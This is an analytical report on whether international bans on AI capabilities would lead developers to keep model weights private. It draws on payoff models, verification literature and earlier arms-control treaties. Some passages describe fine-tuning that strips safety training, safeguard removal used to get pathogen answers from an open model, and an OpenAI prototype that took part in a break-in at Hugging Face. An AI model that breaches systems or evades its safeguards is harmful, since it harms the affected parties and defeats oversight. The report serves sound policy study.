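# Whether bans on AI capabilities would push developers from open release to closed programs

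## What does the claim say, and what terms does it rest on?

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and either sell access to the model or use it only internally. Since 2025, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have pressed governments to agree on international bans on AI systems with certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

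Such a ban would be easiest to enforce against published models, because anyone can download one and test it. Developers might respond by publishing less. Spelled out, the claim has four steps:

1. Violations of the ban are easier to prove in a model with public weights than in a model with private ones.
2. Developers and states know this.
3. Some of them therefore keep weights private that they would otherwise have published.
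4. The public then knows less about what AI can do.

Any of these steps could fail. A developer may know that private models are hard to check and still publish its weights, and the public may lose little if most of its knowledge comes from elsewhere. The argument also leaves open whether the shift would be bad on balance, since criminals cannot download weights that stay private.

The claim depends heavily on the detection gap, which is the chance that someone finds a violation in a published model minus the chance that someone finds the same violation in a private one. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in published models and 30% in private ones (invented figures), the gap is 60 percentage points. If the gap were zero, a violator would gain nothing by hiding the weights. The size of the gap depends on verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI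 Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations.

### Weights, access and hidden ability

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The weights are easy to copy, and a developer who has published them cannot take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore treats releasing weights as irreversible.

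An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. The term is narrower than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases that developers describe as open leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

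The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service, or not at all. The public can send questions to a commercial closed model and compare the answers. It cannot do this with an internal-only model, which only the organisation or state that built it uses, and it may not know that the model exists. "Going closed" therefore covers a range of outcomes, and the public loses much more knowledge when models become internal-only than when they are offered as commercial services.

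Fine-tuning is additional training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. People use it to adapt models to fields such as medicine or law, but it can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which as few as ten adversarial examples undid a model's safety training, for less than $0.20. This worked on both Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service.

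Elicitation means prompting a model cleverly, giving it tools or training it further to find out the most it can do. A model that declines to discuss a pathogen may still have the relevant knowledge, so a tester who accepts the refusal has learned little about the model's capability. Under *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning, but they can judge a proprietary model as its provider runs it, with refusal training and monitoring in place. An open-weight model would then cross a danger threshold at a lower level of as-released capability than a proprietary one.

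The reasoning is sound as an account of risk, since nobody can monitor a downloaded copy. But a ban based on it could prohibit one model and allow another with identical weights, only because the developer had published the first. A developer whose model was close to the limit would then have a reason to keep it closed, even if inspectors could test open and closed models equally well.

### Capabilities, behaviours and uses

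A capability ban prohibits AI systems that can do a specified dangerous thing, whether or not anyone has used them to do it. One example, from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, is a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. A system that could copy itself to another server without authorisation would break this rule even if it never made a copy.

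A ban on a use instead restricts what people do with a system. For example, the campaign's list includes a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI. A state could own the world's most capable model and still comply if it kept the model out of the chain of command. A ban on a behaviour restricts what a system does in operation, such as letting users believe they are talking to a human. The campaign lists that example under uses, while its "behaviors" category refers to what AI systems can do and so consists largely of capability bans. People in this field use these terms loosely, so it helps to check what a proposed rule forbids before relying on its label.

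The distinction matters in practice because the three kinds of rule require different proof. Someone deceived by a chatbot may complain. But a model can have a capability for years without it ever leading to an incident, so proving that the capability exists requires access to the model to test it.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the international debate on red lines as largely about capabilities, with developers having to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a specified dangerous capability. This approach fits poorly with the existing governance of those twenty jurisdictions. A rule in that form would also not cover models used only internally, because they never reach the market.

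Many proposals to limit AI do not use capability tests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, and Scher and Thiergart use a similar threshold as a stand-in for risk. Inspectors would check compliance at the chips and data centres, so it would matter much less whether the developer later published the model. The four-step claim applies most strongly to bans enforced by testing finished models.

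### Bans on development and bans on release

A ban on development forbids building or holding a model with the specified capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for such a ban. Its first article would require each party not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (roughly, AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every domain) and to prevent others from doing so within its borders.

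A ban on release forbids publishing or transferring the model but lets the developer keep it. One example is the Global Call's suggested rule against the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Members of the US Congress have also repeatedly introduced bills that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes bans on both training and release among its measures against proliferation. Authorities could stop dangerous models from being trained or restrict the broad release of models with high-risk capabilities.

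A developer who keeps a model's weights private complies with a ban on release, and any loss of public evidence results from the rule working as written. Under a ban on development, a developer who builds the forbidden model and hides its weights is evading the law, so enforcement has failed and public evidence is lost as well.

The detection gap also matters mainly under a ban on development, where a developer has something to hide, or at least fears that a tester might find something. A careful developer could believe that its model complies and still prefer not to give the weights to thousands of strangers with an incentive to prove otherwise. Under a ban on release, the gap isn't needed to explain why weights stay private, because publishing them is itself the offence.

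Some proposed rules fall between the two. One example in the Global Call would prohibit deploying AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction. A model used only by a laboratory's own staff could be legal or illegal under such a rule, depending on whether the rule is drafted to count internal use as deployment.

A ban on holding a model is also hard to check once someone has built it. *The Closing Window* argues that deleting a dangerous model would not resolve the problem, because copies may exist, and that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider. The paper recommends at least monitoring what the developer runs on its computers afterwards and continuing to watch for leaked weights.

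### Where international red lines stand

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Its launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), set the end of 2026 as the deadline for an agreement. More than 300 prominent figures have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but they report that the same six concerns came up at each of their workshops: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; offensive hacking; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and the safety of children.

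Others have made narrower or broader demands. Miotti (2026) calls for a treaty against one class of system in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that a UN scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm and was outpacing governments' ability to adapt. In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

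During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel would not prohibit anything, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

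The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the closest thing to a binding international rule. The Global Call describes it as technology-neutral and notes that it does not regulate the technology. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, but only within the EU. The American and Chinese commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons also concerns a use of AI. National rules, including one that China drafted in 2026, bind only those within each country's jurisdiction.

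No binding international capability ban exists in December 2026, so the four-step claim is a prediction. The evidence for or against it has to be indirect, such as how people behaved under older bans on weapons and research, or how AI companies have reacted to the regulation they already face.

### Who has made the argument

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper best explain the difference in detectability in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026). They argue that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model and check whether it meets a standard, whereas checking a closed model requires either trust or specialised infrastructure between countries. Scher and Thiergart's account of what that infrastructure must achieve supports this argument. An inspector of another country's model must be sure that it is the right model, that the test reveals neither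 side's secrets, and that the test itself is good.

Loke and Casper, however, draw a hopeful conclusion from how easy open weights are to check. They want Washington and Beijing to cooperate on open-weight models first and move on to red lines for both open and proprietary models later. They do not consider whether rules that start with open-weight models would encourage developers to make fewer of them.

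Researchers on verification expect secrecy. Scher and Thiergart predict that if an agreement prohibited large training runs, attempts to evade it would be covert, perhaps with the work spread thinly over many data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 verification mechanisms, with a separate group for covert projects. These works address hidden training and do not examine developers who would have published a model but now decide against it.

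Defenders of open models discuss that decision in a separate literature. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that closed developers can more easily comply with licensing and export controls and manage uncertain liability because they keep custody of their models, and that such rules discourage open release. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise warns that American rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones. Both attribute the shift to legal burden, whether or not developers fear detection.

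Gomes comes closest to stating the whole chain. He writes that restricting access to open-weight models "may reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk". But his account is mainly about users, who turn to unofficial tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips when they lose legitimate access. He says little about how developers choose whether to publish their models.

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence make a cruder version of the claim. They say a ban would push research underground or towards less trustworthy states, according to Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*. Supporters partly concede this. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, allows that some researchers might form an underground network, but replies that AI research would slow down a lot if it were illegal. Both sides could be right, since a ban could reduce the total amount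 of dangerous work while hiding more of what remains.

No published source appears to connect all four steps. The least documented link is between detection and publication, where a developer withholds a model it could release because outsiders might find a banned capability in it.

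## Why might a capability ban make developers keep weights private?

Private weights make a violation harder to discover, but how much harder depends on who uses the model and who is looking.

### Where the detection gap comes from

Outsiders can remove a published model's safeguards and then test it for as long as they like. MacCarthy (2026) says in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that removing them sometimes takes only minutes. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus in a laboratory, and the model answered. An expert would still have to check whether the answer was any good, but nobody could block Yoon's account or patch his copy before he asked again.

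Not everyone can do this with the largest models. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses this case to show that people may be able to download a model but not use it. A small university group, for example, might not have the hardware to run Kimi K3. Rival companies and government institutes do, so a violation would probably still come out.

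The developer of a commercial closed model controls what outsiders see. It can filter answers, log questions, suspend the accounts of people who probe too hard, and change the model between tests. Outside testers learn little from a refusal, whereas the developer's own staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). This difference is smaller when the developer sells fine-tuning.

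Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally. User reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny all help expose problems in released systems, but a system that never leaves the company receives none of them. Kwon and Casper illustrate the difficulty with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let regulators demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which developer to ask. A company could violate the act undetected for years unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

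### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a developer is considering a model that would violate a capability ban. It can build the model and publish the weights, build it and keep the weights private, or not build it. Each option is worth

V − p × F

where V is the option's value to the developer before any penalty, p is the chance that the authorities detect the violation, and F is the penalty, in the same units as V. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer.

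Suppose publishing a model is worth 60 to a developer, keeping it closed is worth 40, and not building it is worth 0. The chance of detection is 0.9 if the developer publishes and 0.3 if it keeps the model closed. Without a ban there is no penalty, so the developer publishes. If a ban imposes a penalty of 70 on detection, publishing yields 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 and keeping the model closed yields 40 − 0.3 × 70 = 19, so the developer builds the forbidden model and keeps the weights private.

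| Penalty (F) | Publish | Keep closed | Do not build | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | Publish |
| 30 | 33 | 31 | 0 | Publish |
| 50 | 15 | 25 | 0 | Keep closed |
| 70 | −3 | 19 | 0 | Keep closed |
| 140 | −66 | −2 | 0 | Do not build |

The developer switches from publishing the weights to keeping them private at a penalty of about 33, and gives up the model at about 133. Between those values, the ban reduces openness without preventing the model. More generally, the developer does better by keeping the weights private when the detection gap multiplied by the penalty exceeds the extra value of publishing. In the example with a penalty of 70, the product is 0.6 × 70 = 42, which exceeds the extra value of 20.

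Better detection could also stop the developer. At a penalty of 70, the closed option is worth less than zero once p for closed models exceeds about 0.57 (40/70). This works only if the penalty is high enough to make publishing unattractive too. At a penalty of 50, publishing is still worth 15 despite a 90% chance of punishment. If p for closed models rose above 0.5, the developer would publish instead, and the forbidden weights would be available to everyone.

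If a developer means to comply but cannot rule out a violation, the expected penalty is proportional to the chance that the model has the banned capability. With a penalty of 70, keeping the weights private would be better for the developer than publishing them only if the developer put that chance above about 48%. With a penalty of 500, the threshold would be about 7%. Very severe penalties could therefore lead developers to offer many lawful models only through closed services as well.

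The model leaves out that real developers could change what they build, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data or publishing a weaker version. In the example with a penalty of 70, releasing any lawful open model worth more than 19 would be better than hiding the forbidden one.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer's decision in more detail, but under the opposite kind of rule. The regulator penalises models that are not open enough, much as the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties. The developer chooses a degree of openness between 0 and 1, and earns a share of the revenue from a closed model but mainly reputation from a fully open one. The stronger the model is to begin with, the more the developer prefers to keep it closed, even when openness would bring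 large gains in reputation. Developers of the strongest models may pay the penalty as a business expense, and if the rules are too harsh, the developer releases nothing.

Developers of strong models already tend to keep their weights private, and a capability ban would push them further that way. This tendency makes it easier to move them toward closed release than open release, but it also suggests that many of the strongest models would be closed with or without a ban.

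### Models that turn out to be illegal after release

A developer may publish a model that passes every available test and learn two years later that it violates the ban. Someone may have found a better prompt, connected the model to new software or fine-tuned it on data that did not exist at release. According to Kwon and Casper, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most powerful models to update their safety reports when capabilities change materially, for example because a model gains access to more tools or uses more computing power to answer.

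The developer of a closed model can respond to such a discovery by blocking some requests, retraining the model or withdrawing it. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's internal prototypes took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. If the company had already published the weights, it could not have done anything about the copies.

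Suppose there is a 10% chance each year (another invented figure) that someone discovers a banned capability in a model that looked lawful. A developer who retires a closed model after one year runs a 10% risk. If the developer has published the weights, the risk reaches 41% over five years and keeps rising, because the weights can't be withdrawn. Commey recommends that developers review their release decisions when running costs fall sharply or users remove safeguards, but such a review can only change future releases.

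Developers can't recall weights once they have released them, and someone may later discover that the model has a banned capability. If authorities treat every copy in circulation as a continuing violation, a careful developer has good reason to keep weights private even when it believes the model is safe. That would be true even if inspectors could test closed models perfectly. The reason would not apply if authorities judged a release by the tests that existed at the time, because the developer would not be penalized for later discoveries.

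### The incentive not to test

A ban can also make developers reluctant to find out what their models can do. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses a similar problem with ordinary products, where firms can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If the law requires a firm to disclose what it learns, bad news reduces demand for the product. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Testing is therefore worth more to firms when disclosure is voluntary, so more of them test. Either rule can be better for society, because under mandatory disclosure consumers learn everything that firms know, but firms know less.

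In this model, a firm still gains something from testing when it must disclose the results. A ban that punished only developers who knew about a dangerous capability could remove that gain. Suppose a law-abiding developer has an open model worth 60, with a 20% chance that the model has the banned capability. If the developer does not test, it can publish the model and keep the 60. If it tests, it has an 80% chance of being able to publish and a 20% chance of having to shelve the model, so the expected value is 48. Testing therefore lowers the expected value by 12, not counting the cost of the tests.

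Ignorance protects the developer much less if the penalty applies whether or not it knew about the violation. With a penalty of 70 and a 0.9 chance of detection, publishing an untested model that has a 20% chance of violating the ban yields 60 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 70 = 47.4, slightly less than the 48 from testing. With a penalty of 100, it yields 42, which is 6 less than testing.

This fits older work on strict liability, under which firms pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) showed that strict liability can lead those who create risks to acquire the socially optimal amount of information about them. Polinsky and Shavell add that mandatory disclosure makes no difference under strict liability, because customers expect full compensation either way. The comparison with a capability ban is loose, because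 strict liability makes a firm pay for harm that has happened, while a ban penalises an ability that may never hurt anyone.

This work isn't a general case against disclosure duties either. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure can lead people to spend too much on acquiring information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. But developers do seem reluctant to disclose information that may increase their legal exposure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) discusses this reluctance and suggests protecting companies from liability for what they report.

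A developer can avoid learning whether its model has a banned capability much more easily if it keeps the weights private. If it publishes an untested model, outsiders can test it, but if it keeps the model closed, the capability may go undetected for years. The EU's Code of Practice, for instance, requires a provider to reassess a model if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier safety justification. A provider that rarely tests its model will seldom have such grounds, although the code also calls for evaluations throughout a model's life.

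### What could expose a closed model

The figure of 0.3 for closed models may be too low, even without the inspections that a well-designed treaty might add, partly because employees could report violations. Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* acknowledges that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret. If each insider independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one of them did would be 26% with 30 insiders and over 57% with 85. With 85 insiders, a penalty of 70 would then be enough to deter the developer in the example.

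But insiders can only report violations they know about. Kwon and Casper point out that whistleblowing depends on employees recognising a problem, understanding that it matters to regulators and accepting the risk to their careers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, and New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, has no comparable protection. If a developer has avoided testing for the banned capability, its staff may not know of any violation to report.

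Private weights may also leak. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before its planned open release, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Outsiders can test a leaked model as freely as a published one. Several researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) doubted that companies could keep their advances secret for long, given espionage and staff moving between employers.

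Foreign intelligence agencies would be looking too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies mainly on its member states for intelligence, reasoning that they already have a strong motive to watch anyone capable of building superintelligence. Satellites would help these agencies find large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It also reports that hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have no known owner.

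An established AI company could hide a forbidden model in a publicly known data centre, because satellite images would not show what the model can do. To find out, intelligence agencies would need human sources or intercepted communications, as they have needed for secret weapons programmes.

Sometimes an accident exposes a closed model. An outside victim can reveal that something dangerous has happened, but tracing it to a particular closed model may still require the developer's cooperation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face discovered the July 2026 break-in itself but did not know which model was behind it. The public learned that an unreleased model was involved because OpenAI said so.

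Customers and investors might also become suspicious of a developer that refused outside tests. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, consumers treat a firm's silence as a bad sign, but only a limited one, because some silent firms have never tested their products. Similarly, a developer that violated the ban and kept its weights private would not stand out, because most leading developers keep their best weights private for commercial reasons.

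However, the authorities and the public might punish a developer caught concealing a violation more harshly than one that violated the ban openly. If concealment raised the penalty for the closed model from 70 to 140, keeping it would be worth −2, and the developer would not build it.

Criminal law could deter many people even if detection remained unlikely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* informally estimates that a ban backed by possible prison sentences would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The estimate is speculative and assumes credible enforcement. If it is roughly right, most would-be violators would not build at all, leaving fewer hidden models than the example with a penalty of 70 suggests. States are harder to deter this way because they face only the penalties that other states are willing to impose.

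### How much developers gain from openness

The example assumes that publishing is worth 20 more than keeping the model closed. Many developers gain much less than that from openness, and some would lose money by publishing. Commey explains that closed access protects subscription revenue, provides data about how people use the model, and gives the developer control over what others build on it. If closing were worth 60 and publishing 40, the developer would keep the weights private even without a ban.

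Developers with other business models benefit from open release. It can spread a developer's technology, attract useful additions from outsiders, undercut a competitor's paid product or turn a model into an industry standard. Meta has acknowledged that it benefits when many people build on its models. A cloud company can earn money either way, by renting out computers to run open models or selling access to closed ones. These gains give some developers a reason to keep their weights public, but there are no good figures on their size.

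Financial pressure also affects whether developers are likely to sell access to closed models or keep them internal. In ten of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, researchers argued that companies would release systems able to automate AI research because these companies depend on investors and revenue. Such a company would probably respond to a ban by selling filtered access to its model, which outsiders could still test. AI laboratories inside large technology companies may be better able to afford keeping models internal. Some of the researchers also expected companies to sell restricted versions while keeping the most advanced systems for themselves.

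Some developers already offer hosted access and also publish weights. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. Such a developer could skip publication, keep its hosting income and lose only what publication would have added. If publication added 5 instead of 20, with the same chances of detection as before, a penalty of 9 would be enough to make keeping the weights private the better choice.

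## Did earlier weapons and research bans drive work into secrecy?

The payoff model suggests that a ban can push developers towards secrecy when open violations are much easier to find than hidden ones. Governments faced a similar choice under three older treaties. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned possession but provided for no inspections. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention combined a ban with declarations and inspections. Secret work continued under all three, but much of it had been secret before, so the treaties didn't cause all of the secrecy.

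### Biological weapons: a ban that nobody could check

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's written testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

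The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the day it took effect in March 1975. Part of the work took place at Biopreparat, which CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes as an ostensibly civilian organisation. Biopreparat ran a secret programme, code-named Ferment, to genetically engineer new strains of pathogens. Together with laboratories under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it formed a network of 40 to 50 facilities. Leitenberg writes that its reserve factories could have begun producing thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

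Foreign governments had an early clue in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Much stronger evidence came in 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. The United States and Britain protested privately the next year, and Soviet officials drafted a denial. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told the Biopreparat official who delivered the draft that he knew none of it was true. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

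The Soviet biological weapons programme was secret long before the treaty. Zilinskas (2016) traces it to a secret decree of 1928 in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. When the defence commissar hinted in a 1938 speech that the country had biological weapons, the leadership considered this a serious indiscretion. Leitenberg says the decision to expand the programme came at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty opened for signature, while Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971.

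The motives Zilinskas describes also had little to do with a ban. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov saw weapons as a way to get money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. Soviet officials also suspected that the United States was still making biological weapons in secret.

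American intelligence had encouraged Soviet suspicions of a hidden US biological weapons programme by feeding the Soviets false reports of one. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says the deception may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

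The United States announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969, before there was a treaty, and let journalists watch the destruction of its stocks. But when the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. In mandatory briefings, the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. Voluntary openness evidently did not convince a suspicious rival that the programme had ended.

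The Soviet biological weapons programme was already secret, but the Biological Weapons Convention probably made it more so. Until the convention took effect in 1975, international law prohibited the use of biological weapons but not their possession, so exposure would have been embarrassing but would not have proved a treaty violation, as it would have afterwards. Biopreparat's civilian cover fits this explanation, although it would have had other advantages, such as easier contact with foreign scientists.

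### Why states refuse inspections

Inspections could expose secret work, but states often refuse them even when a deal would benefit both sides. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they refuse because inspections that reveal whether a state is cheating may also reveal where it is weak, and a rival could use that information in a war or an arms race.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps to the deal if

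[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where S is the most it could lose if the deal collapsed, G is its gain from arming successfully and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the watching state needs to detect at least one failed attempt in three. If the gain from arming rises to 80, it needs to detect two in three.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. If inspectors learn too much, the inspecting state may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. For example, if a deal needs a detection rate of two in three, but anything above one in two would expose the inspected state to attack, no level of inspection works. Coe and Vaynman find that without this upper limit, the two states can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

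Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had nothing illegal left to hide, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it was also responsible for concealing weapons work. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

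A ban is only one possible reason for secrecy. In their paper's appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that an arming state stays closed to protect its position in a future conflict, even when there is no deal and its rival already knows it is arming. By the same reasoning, a government with a powerful military AI model would probably keep the weights private whether or not a treaty prohibited the model.

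When states reached agreements, they often limited weapons that they could count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making warplanes and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. Spending on large warships fell while other kinds of arming continued. A ban enforced mainly against open-weight models could similarly limit the models that outsiders can test while other AI development continued.

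In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe score 24 weapon technologies on two traits to find which make this problem worst. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. The second is how widely armies and civilian industries use the technology, which matters because inspectors of a common technology see many unrelated secrets. Military and civilian nuclear programs are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so states could accept inspections of nuclear plants without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

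Arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and place cyber weapons, recent drones and modern biotechnology in it. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

The scores do not explain everything, though. Chemical and modern biological weapons are both scored as hard to distinguish, rare in armies and common in civilian industry, yet states accepted intrusive inspections only for chemical weapons. Technology narrowed the negotiators' options, but something else, such as politics or the attitude of industry, must explain the difference.

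### Nuclear tests: the lawful option was underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty did not ban all underground tests because its negotiators could not agree on inspections. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, Soviet negotiators regarded compulsory inspections as a cover for espionage. In August 1963, the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

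All three then tested only underground. The numbers below follow commonly used counts, which can differ slightly.

| Country | Atmosphere, water or space, to end of 1962 | Underground, to end of 1962 | Underground, 1963 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 85 | 730 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 22 |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 544 nuclear tests by the end of 1962, and 1,246 from 1963, when they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, until they stopped testing in the early 1990s. The treaty achieved an important aim, reducing radioactive fallout, but did not stop the development of new weapons. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

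The move underground also reduced what outsiders could learn. After an atmospheric test, other countries could collect airborne debris and analyse it for clues to the bomb's design. A well-contained underground test left them mostly with seismic waves, which they could use to estimate the size of the explosion. Small tests could escape public notice. In 1993, the US Department of Energy disclosed 204 previously unannounced tests, about a quarter of all American underground tests.

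The move to underground nuclear testing after the 1963 test ban treaty is better evidence than Biopreparat that a ban can push work out of sight. The United States was already moving its tests underground before the treaty, but the Soviet Union had tested underground only twice. The treaty did not require anyone to conceal lawful tests, so American silence about them was a separate decision. But the treaty made that silence more practical, because a government could hardly hide an explosion in the open air.

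Better instruments gradually restored some of the lost visibility. An international network built for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, detected all six of North Korea's announced underground tests between 2006 and 2017.

### Chemical weapons: inspections and their limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to declare their weapons, their weapons factories and many civilian chemical plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared sites and watch the weapons being destroyed. By July 2023, they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

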